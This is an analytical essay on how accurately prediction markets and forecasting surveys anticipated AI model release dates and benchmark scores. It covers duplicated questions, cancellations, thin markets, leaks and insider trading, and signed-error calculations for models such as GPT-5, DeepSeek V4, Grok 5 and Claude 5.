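Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Apr 2024?* belongs to a series of monthly markets. By mid-April 2025, fifteen of them had resolved NO, with deadlines from the start of February 2024 to the start of April 2025. All fifteen answers follow from one fact, that GPT-5 was not out by the end of March 2025, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen separate failed milestones would be.

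To see how much this matters, imagine adding the fifteen markets to twenty unrelated AI questions on which the crowd's average signed error was exactly zero. Give each of the fifteen an error of +0.25, the average of the September 2024 ladder. The combined average is:

(15 × 0.25 + 20 × 0) ÷ 35 ≈ +0.11

Counting the delay only once gives 0.25 ÷ 21, or about +0.01. Almost all of the apparent bias in the first figure arises because a Manifold user wrote a market for every month.

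The repeated questions also make a result look more certain than it is. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent questions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For fifteen questions with a correlation of 0.8, that gives 15 ÷ 12.2, or the equivalent of about 1.2 independent questions. The 0.8 is a guess, and neighbouring months are more strongly correlated than distant ones, but any plausible correlation gives a number far below fifteen.

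The best way to count a ladder once is to combine its rungs into one distribution and calculate where the outcome falls in it. If the rungs don't cover enough of the range for that, we can keep just one, such as the one priced closest to 50% on the snapshot day. That choice is safe because it depends only on the forecast.

Markets on exact days need the same treatment. Polymarket had a separate market on whether GPT-5 would be released on August 8, 2025, with 359 traders. The model came out on August 7, so the market resolved NO, although anyone who bet on YES was off by one day. At most one market in a set of exact-day markets can resolve YES. If the prices in the complete set add up to 100%, the signed errors add up to zero whichever listed day is right, but they don't if the analyst has prices for only some of the days.

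Questions on different platforms can also be duplicates. The August launch of GPT-5 resolved Metaculus's questions on when OpenAI would announce the model, whether it would do so in 2025 and when the public would get access. It also resolved several sets of markets on Manifold and Polymarket, so all of these questions belong in one group.

Questions about different companies can also be linked, though more loosely. In the 2021 study, demand from bitcoin miners had raised the price of graphics chips and pushed the answer to one question far outside its expected range. A chip shortage could also delay several laboratories at once. Nobody can remove every such link, so even a sample with one entry per launch contains less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

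### Cancelled and overdue questions

Annulled and ambiguous questions get no score, so most datasets leave them out. This can bias the sample, because annulment is sometimes related to AI progress. For example, Metaculus describes questions that have no clear way to resolve NO and can realistically end only as YES or annulled. An analyst who keeps only the scored questions of this kind will find that all of them resolved YES.

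The usual danger with AI questions is that the measure needed to resolve them stops being available. Metaculus annulled a question about when an AI program would make better Metaculus forecasts than humans, on which the crowd's median was August 2032. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, publishes a figure that many markets rely on. In a comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a user described a rough poll of METR's staff about the figure for the end of 2026. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would get a clear answer. If METR stopped publishing because models had become too capable for its tasks to measure, the cancelled question would be one on which AI had advanced especially fast.

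Counting every cancelled question as YES, and then every one as NO, shows how much cancellations could affect the result. If 8 out of 100 yes-or-no questions are cancelled, which is about Metaculus's historical rate, the average signed error differs by 0.08 between the two counts. A bias smaller than that could come entirely from the cancellations. The range is often narrower, because the facts show how a cancelled question would probably have resolved.

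Overdue questions are easier to miss. When the 2021 study came out, a question writer told the analyst of plans to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks, but eighteen months later that hadn't happened. With only 64 usable answers, up to 40 missing ones could change almost any conclusion. The overdue questions have passed their scheduled dates, so the filter doesn't exclude them, and the analyst has to work out their answers from the written rules.

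### Thin markets

A market with few traders gives a noisy forecast. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, Expertium found that prices in lightly traded play-money markets predicted outcomes only slightly better than always forecasting the share of such markets that resolve YES. Real-money markets show a similar pattern. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi beat every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races of a US election, but that its markets on individual House districts, which ran for six days with little trading, were less accurate.

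Having few traders makes a market noisier, but noise alone does not push the average in one direction, and a small crowd can be right. The Manifold ladder whose forecast was within a day of GPT-5's release included a market with only 19 traders. The bigger risk is that removing thin markets will skew the sample towards YES. Rumours of a launch attract traders, so a market heading for YES may pass a minimum trader count that a quiet market heading for NO never reaches. The minimum should therefore apply to the number of traders on the snapshot day. If only the final count is available, it is safer to keep the thin markets and give them less weight.

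### Questions written because something seemed likely

People write questions about events they can imagine, usually when a rumour or announcement has made one seem close. According to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site for recording predictions, gave too much probability to YES, and the excess seemed to grow with the time left before resolution. Most of the PredictionBook questions were about whether a particular thing would happen. One possible explanation is that forecasters neglect how rarely such things happen, because it feels wrong to give a plausible story a probability below 10%.

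Who writes the question may also matter. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. It tests several explanations, including that other traders start from the opening price set by the person whose goal it is. A forecast copied from an AI market in its first hour might likewise reflect one enthusiast's opinion.

A single topic with many questions can also dominate a platform's average. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, Expertium counted 6,082 markets about New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved YES, and suspected that they caused much of Manifold's overall tendency to overestimate the chance of YES. If so, that overall bias is a poor basis for adjusting AI forecasts.

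The questions are still usable if their writers chose them using only what people knew at the time. A calibrated crowd would then be right on average, because it could take the same rumours into account. But there are no questions about AI advances that nobody thought to ask about, so a sample can't show how badly forecasters would have underestimated them. At most, it can show whether crowds expected too much of the milestones that people had in mind.

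### A checklist for inclusion

1. Take every question in a category or tournament, or every result of a fixed search, and save the list before looking up any answers.
2. Keep a question only if more progress clearly means YES, a higher score or an earlier date. Reverse the forecast for questions that ask whether something will *not* happen.
3. Find the deadline in the wording. Leave the question out if any possible answer could still have been unknown on the day of collection, however early it resolved.
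4. For date questions with a surviving curve, add the open ones back by using the crowd's probability of the event happening by the collection day.
5. Apply any minimum number of forecasters on the snapshot day, not at the end.
6. Group together all questions that the same launch, test result or announcement settles, on every platform, and give each group the weight of one question.
7. List the cancelled and overdue questions. Settle the ones that the facts allow, then calculate the result with the rest counted first as YES and then as NO.
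8. Put AI questions beside questions of the same form on other subjects, with the same rules for both.

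## Release dates of other AI models

GPT-5 is one launch, so its delay is weak evidence about forecasts for other models. Four more models have usable market prices from before the outcome. DeepSeek V4 came out later than traders expected, and Grok 5 had not come out by mid-November 2026. Claude 5 came out about two months earlier than traders expected, and GPT-5.5 came out roughly when they expected.

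### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4, the successor to its V3 model, on April 24, 2026, as Muller (2026) reported in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*. Many traders had expected it in March. Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* would have resolved YES if the company had released or even announced a model of that name that month. Its creator noted that a related market put the chance at about 69%.

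One trader bought YES at 80%, citing several press reports that DeepSeek would launch V4 that week, before China's annual political meetings. The trader probably wrote the undated comment on March 1 or 2, since it mentions "30 days of runway" and meetings starting on March 4. DeepSeek missed the end-of-March deadline by 24 days, so the signed error was +0.80.

Later comments on the page also mention how many days were left. On March 13, a trader bought NO at 64% and then offered to buy more at 48%. By March 15, two bets of 200 mana each, with no news to explain them, had pushed the price back up to 78%. Together they were less than half of the free mana that Manifold gives each new user. The latest price on the page, which is undated, is 10%. The signed error for this market could therefore be anywhere from +0.10 to +0.80, depending on the day. The market had only 32 traders, and a robot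 symbol beside several of the trades suggests that software placed them.

Polymarket's traders seem to have been more doubtful. PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 21?* (2026) shows a price of 17.5% nine days before the deadline, which was about March 12. If the chance of a launch was the same every day, that price implies the following chance for the 19 days to the end of March:

1 − (1 − 0.175)^(19 ÷ 9) ≈ 33%

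Manifold's price a day later was between 48% and 64%. Its rules were looser, since an announcement would have been enough, but the large gap between it and Polymarket was probably due more to low trading volume. People had traded only about $1,500 on the Polymarket question.

Another Polymarket page, *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*, shows a higher price of 61.5%, which would be an error of +0.62, but the price has no reliable date. The page also describes the market as settled on April 1, two weeks before its deadline. It lists $99,000 in trading volume, and Struct later recorded $271,000 for the same market, which gives a rough idea of when the price was copied. A companion page, *DeepSeek V4 released by April 7?*, shows 3.2% and is also undated. The two prices were probably copied on different days, since otherwise traders would have thought a launch very unlikely by April 7 but more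 likely than not by April 15. Without reliable dates, neither price belongs in a table of dated forecasts. Omitting them makes little difference, because one launch should count only once, even though Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?* lists nine Polymarket questions about V4, with $1.3 million traded on them in total.

The rules for the questions with March deadlines did not mention preview versions, but the rules for April 15, which Struct copied, excluded "experimental or preview releases" unless DeepSeek positioned them as its new flagship. DeepSeek then launched V4 as a preview to gather feedback before finalising the model. Coinlive reported three rounds of disputes over whether this counted. In a separate market on the exact date, the last trades Struct recorded priced YES on April 24 at 99.9 cents, so traders were nearly certain by then that the preview would count. If the voters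 had decided that it did not, V4 would officially have come out even later, although anyone could already use it.

Wording had affected V4 prices before. Manifold's *When will Deepseek V4 be released?* covered any successor to V3, whatever its name. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, one trader bet that it qualified. Another replied that V3.1 was plainly an update to the existing model. Some of the probability on August therefore reflected guesses about how the market's creator would read the rules, rather than optimism about AI.

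### Grok 5 and Claude 5

Polymarket opened its first questions on Grok 5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2025. PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* shows a probability of 0.2% for a release by December 31, 2025, and 6% for one by March 31, 2026.

That page is also undated, but it can be dated from its trading volumes. It lists $109,217 traded on the December question. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Grok 5 released by...?* listed a total of $155,863, including $46,646 on a newer question with a June deadline. The remainder is also exactly $109,217, so nobody had traded the December question in the meantime, and PolymarketScan must have recorded its prices at about the end of December. The traders deserve no particular credit for the 0.2% forecast, because the deadline had almost passed when they made it.

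Traders were also right to doubt the next two deadlines. The price for a release by June 30 was 9% in late April, according to Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?*, and 11% in mid-May. These prices are imprecise. Among the May trades listed on Struct, YES sold for between 12 and 28.5 cents within about a day, and one person bought NO at 56 cents, equivalent to a YES price of 44 cents. The largest trade that day was worth $141.

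Traders had much more confidence in the autumn deadline. On June 3, 2026, ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026) showed Kalshi prices of 14% for a release before July 1, 83% before October 1 and 87% before January 1, 2027. Despite the page's title, the questions had those later deadlines. The median falls between July and October:

(50 − 14) ÷ (83 − 14) × 92 days ≈ 48 days

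Counting 48 days from July 1 gives August 18. Over the summer the company released several new models, but none of them was Grok 5:

- Grok 4.5 came out in early July, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.
- Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, according to Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*.
- Grok 4.7 was the company's most capable model when it launched on September 21, as Deutscher (2026) wrote in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.
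- On November 10, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was still in training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

Grok 5 was not released by the October deadline, so that question has a signed error of +0.83. By mid-November, the model was nearly three months past the median forecast, and its outcome position was at least 83%. The question about a release before 2027 is still open, so it has no error yet.

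The 83% came from a market with only about $3,200 traded. Kalshi also still showed 3% for a release before April 1, although that date had passed two months earlier without a release. ClearMarket lists January 1, 2027 as the resolution date for all four questions, so perhaps traders didn't want to tie up money for seven months to earn three cents a contract. The 83% is best treated as the view of a few people, although a busier market seems very unlikely to have been near zero.

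xAI's choice of names also explains part of the miss. Polymarket's rules excluded "Grok 4.5 or similar", so the three new models xAI released in less than three months did not count as Grok 5. Traders who bet on Grok 5 because they expected xAI's models to keep improving were right about the improvement but lost the bet. But xAI was also behind its own schedule. In April, Musk planned to release Grok 4.5 by late May, and it came out about six weeks after that.

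Claude 5 was a much happier surprise for anyone betting on speed. On Polymarket's May 2026 ladder, with its 6% by May 31, 18% by June 30 and 81% by September 30, the same arithmetic gives:

(50 − 18) ÷ (81 − 18) × 92 days ≈ 47 days

That puts the median at August 16, within two days of the Grok 5 median. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 68 days early. A list that Struct copied at about that time shows the June 30 question at 100%. Spreading June's 12 points evenly over the month gives an outcome position of about 9%.

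Two almost identical forecasts, made within weeks of each other, missed by more than two months in opposite directions. Looking at only one of them would mislead a reader about how traders err.

The name may also explain some of the surprise about Claude 5. Traders already knew about the Mythos model, but they may have doubted that Anthropic would sell it with a 5 in its name. If so, the 18% understates how likely they thought a powerful new Claude model was by the end of June. A single launch can also affect several questions at once. On Struct's list, six questions about Claude 5 or Claude Mythos, with about $5.2 million traded on them, all stood at 100% after June 9.

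### GPT-5.5 and the full set of cases

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, the day before DeepSeek V4 came out. A week earlier, Polymarket's traders had put the chance of a release by that date at 64%, according to *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026).

GPT-5.5 launched about when traders expected. They had put 64% on a release by April 23, so their median date was no later than that, and the model came out on April 23, the last day that counted. The signed error of 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 looks like an underestimate of AI progress, but the model did not come out before the crowd's median date.

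The table leaves out questions for which only the final trades are still available. Struct has YES trades at 99 cents and above on Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and NO trades at 98 cents and above on an earlier question about whether DeepSeek would release a new V model by April 30, 2025. These prices don't show what traders thought while the answers were still uncertain.

| Question | Price recorded | Price | What happened | Signed error |
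|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 in March 2026 | Manifold, about March 1–2, 2026 | 80% | released April 24 | +0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 by March 21, 2026 | Polymarket, about March 12, 2026 | 17.5% | released April 24 | +0.18 |
| Grok 5 by March 31, 2026 | Polymarket, about December 31, 2025 | 6% | not out by mid-November | +0.06 |
| Grok 5 by June 30, 2026 | Polymarket, late April 2026 | 9% | not out by mid-November | +0.09 |
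| Grok 5 before July 1, 2026 | Kalshi, June 3, 2026 | 14% | not out by mid-November | +0.14 |
| Grok 5 before October 1, 2026 | Kalshi, June 3, 2026 | 83% | not out by mid-November | +0.83 |
| Claude 5 by May 31, 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 6% | released June 9 | +0.06 |
| Claude 5 by June 30, 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 18% | released June 9 | −0.82 |
| Claude 5 by September 30, 2026 | Polymarket, May 2026 | 81% | released June 9 | −0.19 |
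| GPT-5.5 by April 23, 2026 | Polymarket, about April 16, 2026 | 64% | released April 23 | −0.36 |

Seven of the ten errors are positive, but the ten rows cover only four models. Taking one row per model, from the earliest dated copy, gives +0.80 for DeepSeek V4, +0.06 for Grok 5 and −0.36 for GPT-5.5. For Claude 5 there is a choice between deadlines. With the June question the average over the four models is:

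(0.80 + 0.06 − 0.36 − 0.82) ÷ 4 = −0.08

The average is +0.08 with the September question. Using Kalshi's 83% for Grok 5 instead of the 6% from December would raise either average by 0.19. Because the average changes sign depending on which deadline is chosen, it can't support a claim of bias. The models also aren't a random sample, since people mostly copy prices from markets that have attracted attention.

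Outcome positions need fewer arbitrary choices. They are at least 80% for DeepSeek V4, at least 83% for Grok 5 on the June ladder, about 9% for Claude 5 and no more than 64% for GPT-5.5. Across four forecasts, a spread this wide could come from either a well-calibrated crowd or a somewhat overoptimistic one.

### Leaks and insider trading

The market price for GPT-5.5's release changed most in its last two days. It jumped from 61% to 86% on the morning of April 22 (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). On April 23, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it reached 93% before the model came out.

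A leak moves prices quickly because traders can profit from it. Someone who was sure on April 22 that OpenAI would launch the next day could have bought a share for 61 cents and collected a dollar, a 64% return overnight. Miller estimated that about $930 was enough to move the price by five points, so one well-informed person could have shifted it a long way.

Someone who trades on early knowledge of a release date might work for the company. *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading in June 2026 over bets that had won more than $1 million on Polymarket. The case concerned internal data about searches, but a launch date is just as useful to a trader, and an employee who knows it can bet before any leak appears.

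It is unclear how often this happens on AI markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) covers 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and classes 556 of the 12,355 accounts behind them, about 4.5%, as potential insiders. That percentage can't safely be applied to model launches, because a suspicious betting pattern doesn't prove insider trading and the study examines military markets most closely, identifying 152 suspicious accounts there.

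Polymarket's trades are public, so other traders can also copy an insider without knowing what the insider knows. PolyPulse, for example, follows accounts with profitable records and offers to copy their trades automatically, which helps only if those accounts know something others don't. For the March 21 deadline on DeepSeek V4, it was following three accounts, which had bet $933 in total and disagreed with one another.

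Leaks can also be wrong. The trader who paid 80% for DeepSeek V4 relied on several news outlets that agreed with one another, while Miller described the source of the GPT-5.5 leak as much less credible, yet the GPT-5.5 leak was the one that turned out to be right. Looking only at successful launches makes leaks seem more reliable than they are, because it leaves out the markets that settled NO after rumours came to nothing.

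Even with perfectly reliable leaks, accurate short-term forecasts would be little evidence that longer forecasts were accurate. Suppose a fictional company, Northmoor, always announces its launches five days ahead. When a question's deadline is less than five days away, traders already know the answer, so the price is close to 0% or 100% and the Brier score is close to zero. These scores would be the same even if the traders' forecasts three months earlier had been guesses.

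The same contrast appears in two of the real markets. On the last recorded prices, 93% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for DeepSeek V4 in March, the average squared error is:

(0.07² + 0.10²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.007

On the earlier prices of 64% and 80%, it is:

(0.36² + 0.80²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.38

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Two markets are far too few to estimate how bad early forecasts usually are, and one of these was a conspicuous failure. But they show how much a platform's record can depend on whether it is measured with early or late prices.

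Months before a launch, insiders often have no private information about the date, because it depends on how training goes and the company itself may not know. Musk has more access to xAI's plans than anyone trading on its release dates, yet his estimate for Grok 4.5 was off by about six weeks, though he made it little more than a month ahead. In November, he blamed part of the wait for Grok 4.8 on a rewrite of the company's software and said the model did not yet impress him.

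The supply of inside information may also shrink. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (June 2026) described a race among prediction markets to curb insider trading. If they succeed, prices in the last days before a launch could become less accurate even if traders are as good at forecasting as before.

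## Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. It also depends on who ran the test and how, so two honest testers can report very different scores for the same model. Questions about scores therefore need even more careful rules than questions about release dates, since anyone can see whether a company has released a model.

### What counts as a score

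Many of the score questions with surviving forecasts came from a survey that the website AI Digest ran in the winter of 2024–25. Metaculus and Manifold reused its questions, and Manifold resolved its versions using AI Digest's published results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the survey's rules.

On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in Python software, the organisers counted only single attempts. They therefore excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its model o3, which they describe as the best of five attempts. The gap between single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores can be large. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a trader on Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* pointed to an OpenAI agent that had scored 49% with 16 tries. The best single run that the test's maintainers had seen by October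 2025 scored 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

A question's outcome can also depend on who measured the score. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath for its model o3-mini, using its own software around the model. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, one trader objected that this was more than double the score Epoch AI had measured, and thought companies' own figures were worthless. Another trader thought the result was real and should count. An earlier version of the market had already settled on OpenAI's figure. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* makes this kind of dispute less likely because it names one public leaderboard as its source for as long as the leaderboard stays up to date.

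Tests also change while forecasts are open. OSWorld measures whether a model can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, as Epoch AI notes, so forecasts made in 2024 were for a largely different test. FrontierMath changed in June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. Models scored higher across the board on the new version, presumably because some right answers had been marked wrong under the old answer key. Forecasters in 2025 did not expect so many errors. One Metaculus question listed an error rate of "probably 10%" among its considerations.

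Finally, a model's score counts only if somebody runs the test before the deadline. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* covered the hardest part of FrontierMath, where the top score was 18.8% on December 21, 2025. Soon afterwards, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out. The model scored 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Testing the model earlier could have raised the 2025 result by about 12 percentage points without any change in what AI could do.

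### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people answered it. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. This crowd seemed more likely than most to expect too much of AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

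The crowd forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians:

| Test | What it measures | Starting score shown | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing 500 real problems in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 |
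| OSWorld | several hundred simple computer jobs, of which students managed 72.4% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | hundreds of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| RE-Bench | seven machine-learning engineering tasks, where 1 equals an expert's reference solution | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |

The crowd's forecasts were too high on one test, too low on two and almost exact on two. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them, which would make the RE-Bench forecast too low as well.

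The survey's combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close partly by luck, because it pooled two groups whose own medians were not close. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and the model's reported score of 24% immediately beat the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the whole of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median after it was around 10 points too high. The survey's leaderboard has 138 people who responded before the announcement and 275 who responded after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

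Inaccurate starting scores probably explain part of the misses on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench too. Some respondents reasoned upwards from o3's 72% on SWE-bench Verified, but the survey's rules excluded that score, and the best one that counted was about 62%. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. These starting scores were about ten points too high for SWE-bench Verified and ten points too low for Cybench, and the forecasts missed in the same directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low and some SWE-bench respondents started from 55%.

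In their written reasons, respondents argued that companies trained their models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. But in its own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems. To score 88%, one model would have had to solve more problems in a single attempt than all of those models combined.

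Some respondents called Cybench hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Companies were more willing to publish them than those respondents expected. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. But only 127 to 149 people gave a valid range for each test, and five results are too few to show that the same group would do as well in another year. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others, but their accuracy was not significantly different.

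### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models in four areas. A higher level means a more capable model, so the signed error applies. For three of them, respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, a 65% chance of the same rise in model autonomy, and a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened, so the errors were −0.40, −0.35 and −0.70, with an average of −0.48.

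The fourth question, about persuasion, had a forecast of 40%, but it got no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The average becomes −0.26 if the question is counted as a NO and −0.51 if it is counted as a YES, so the crowd expected too little either way. The weapons question is less secure than the others because in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues planned to mark it ambiguous after OpenAI changed how it tracked those risks. OpenAI also sets its own risk levels, so respondents were partly forecasting how cautious the company would be.

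Revenue was a bigger miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An old starting figure again did some of the damage. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, when the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the crowd's growth rate to the better figure gives:

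(16 ÷ 4.7) × 6.4 ≈ $22 billion

That is still more than $8 billion too low. But respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and only about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the survey and reviewed the forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, while the revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Cotra calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful the models will be. The crowd's benchmark forecasts were clearly too high on only one test in five, so Cotra's are not a good guide to them. But the crowd also underestimated revenue, missing half of the industry's sales, which makes it hard to argue that hype inflated its expectations.

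### The same tests on Metaculus and Manifold

Platform users answered most of the same questions, but far fewer people took part. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. The result was 40.7%, far below the median. Manifold's traders were also too optimistic that month. In a short-lived version of the market with cash prizes, they gave a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more.

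By late October expectations had reversed. Traders on the play-money version, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. This was reasonable when the best single run was 29%, but the top score then rose by nearly 12 points in about two months.

Two Metaculus questions about SWE-bench Verified show how much a forecast depends on who takes part. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* had five forecasters in December 2024, and their median was 79.8%, about one point from the result. A question with the same title from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), was open for eight days in February 2025, and its ten forecasters had a median of 94.2%. Manifold traders gave a score of 85% or more a 58% chance that February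 and a 36% chance in October.

Forecasts for Cybench were too low or about right. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had eight forecasters and a median of 70.3%, nearly 12 points below the result. Prices in Manifold's question of the same name were centred almost exactly on the result. For RE-Bench, Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* put the chance of a score of 1.2 or more at 59%, but the result was 1.13.

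Spreading the probability evenly within each bracket gives these outcome positions:

| Test | Forecast | Crowd's median | Result | Outcome position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Metaculus, February 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | above 75% |
| FrontierMath | Manifold, February 2025 | about 56% | 40.7% | 83% |
| FrontierMath | Manifold, October 2025 | below 35% | 40.7% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Metaculus, December 2024 | 79.8% | 80.9% | 45% |
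| SWE-bench Verified | Metaculus, student group, February 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | above 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Manifold, February 2025 | about 86% | 80.9% | 67% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Manifold, October 2025 | about 83% | 80.9% | 60% |
| Cybench | Metaculus, undated | 70.3% | 82% | below 25% |
| Cybench | Manifold, February 2025 | about 81% | 82% | about 50% |
| RE-Bench | Manifold, February 2025 | about 1.26 | 1.13 | 66% |
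| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Manifold, October 2025 | about 19% | 18.8% | 53% |

Most of the rows are above 50%, but many of them repeat the same result. If only the first row for each test is counted, one forecast was much too high, one was much too low, and three had positions between 45% and 66%. Forecasters do seem to have been optimistic in February 2025. o3 had just produced the largest jump so far on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI thinks forecasters slightly overreacted to it. The evidence is weak because the four Manifold markets from that month had between 6 and 15 traders each.

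### Thresholds and the 14% forecast

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved NO. A surviving copy of the forecast on Metaculus shows a 14% chance, so this is not a milestone that forecasters wrongly expected.

The crowd's 14% forecast has a signed error of +0.14, but every question that resolves NO has a positive error. If the crowd were perfectly calibrated, 86 of every 100 questions it put at 14% would still resolve NO, so only a group of similar forecasts could show that 14% was too high.

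The position of the threshold also matters, because a question with a distant threshold can hide an overestimate that a full probability curve would show. The February forecast with a median of 65.7% put a quarter of its probability above 78.5%, so presumably less than a quarter above 85%. Someone with that view would have been right to doubt that the score would reach 85%, but their median would still have been 25 points too high.

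Manifold traders gave a 29% chance in February 2025, and a 5% chance in October, that a model would score 90% or more on SWE-bench Verified. No model did, as the traders had expected. The student group on Metaculus overestimated the models, giving more than a 75% chance of a score above 90%, for a signed error of more than +0.75.

### How the forecasts for 2026 stand

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. Manifold again opened matching markets, whose spring prices can be compared with the results so far.

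In May, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had a median of about 68%, with 84% of the probability on scores below 80%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that on June 12 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version of the test. The year's best score can't fall below that, so the outcome position will be about 6% at most. The market's rules accept an updated version of comparable difficulty, but some of the surprise must come from the corrected answers, which the traders could not have accounted for.

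The pattern is similar over a longer period for the easier part of FrontierMath. The price in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* was 29% in mid-December 2024, just before o3, 55% in spring 2025, and 35% in April 2026. Two months later, Fable 5 scored 87%. The market should resolve YES if its creator accepts the corrected version. All three prices would then be too low by this measure, the last by 0.65.

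A broader measure has risen more slowly than traders expected. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, and the top score in December 2025 was 154. In April 2026, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was about 174. By September 16, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. At the same pace, the top score would reach about 171 by the end of the year, close to Cotra's January forecast of 169 and three points below the traders' median. GPT-6 Astra did better in mathematics, scoring 170 on that version of the index and 164 on the software version. A third market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had a median of just under four months in March and will resolve using data from the end of the year.

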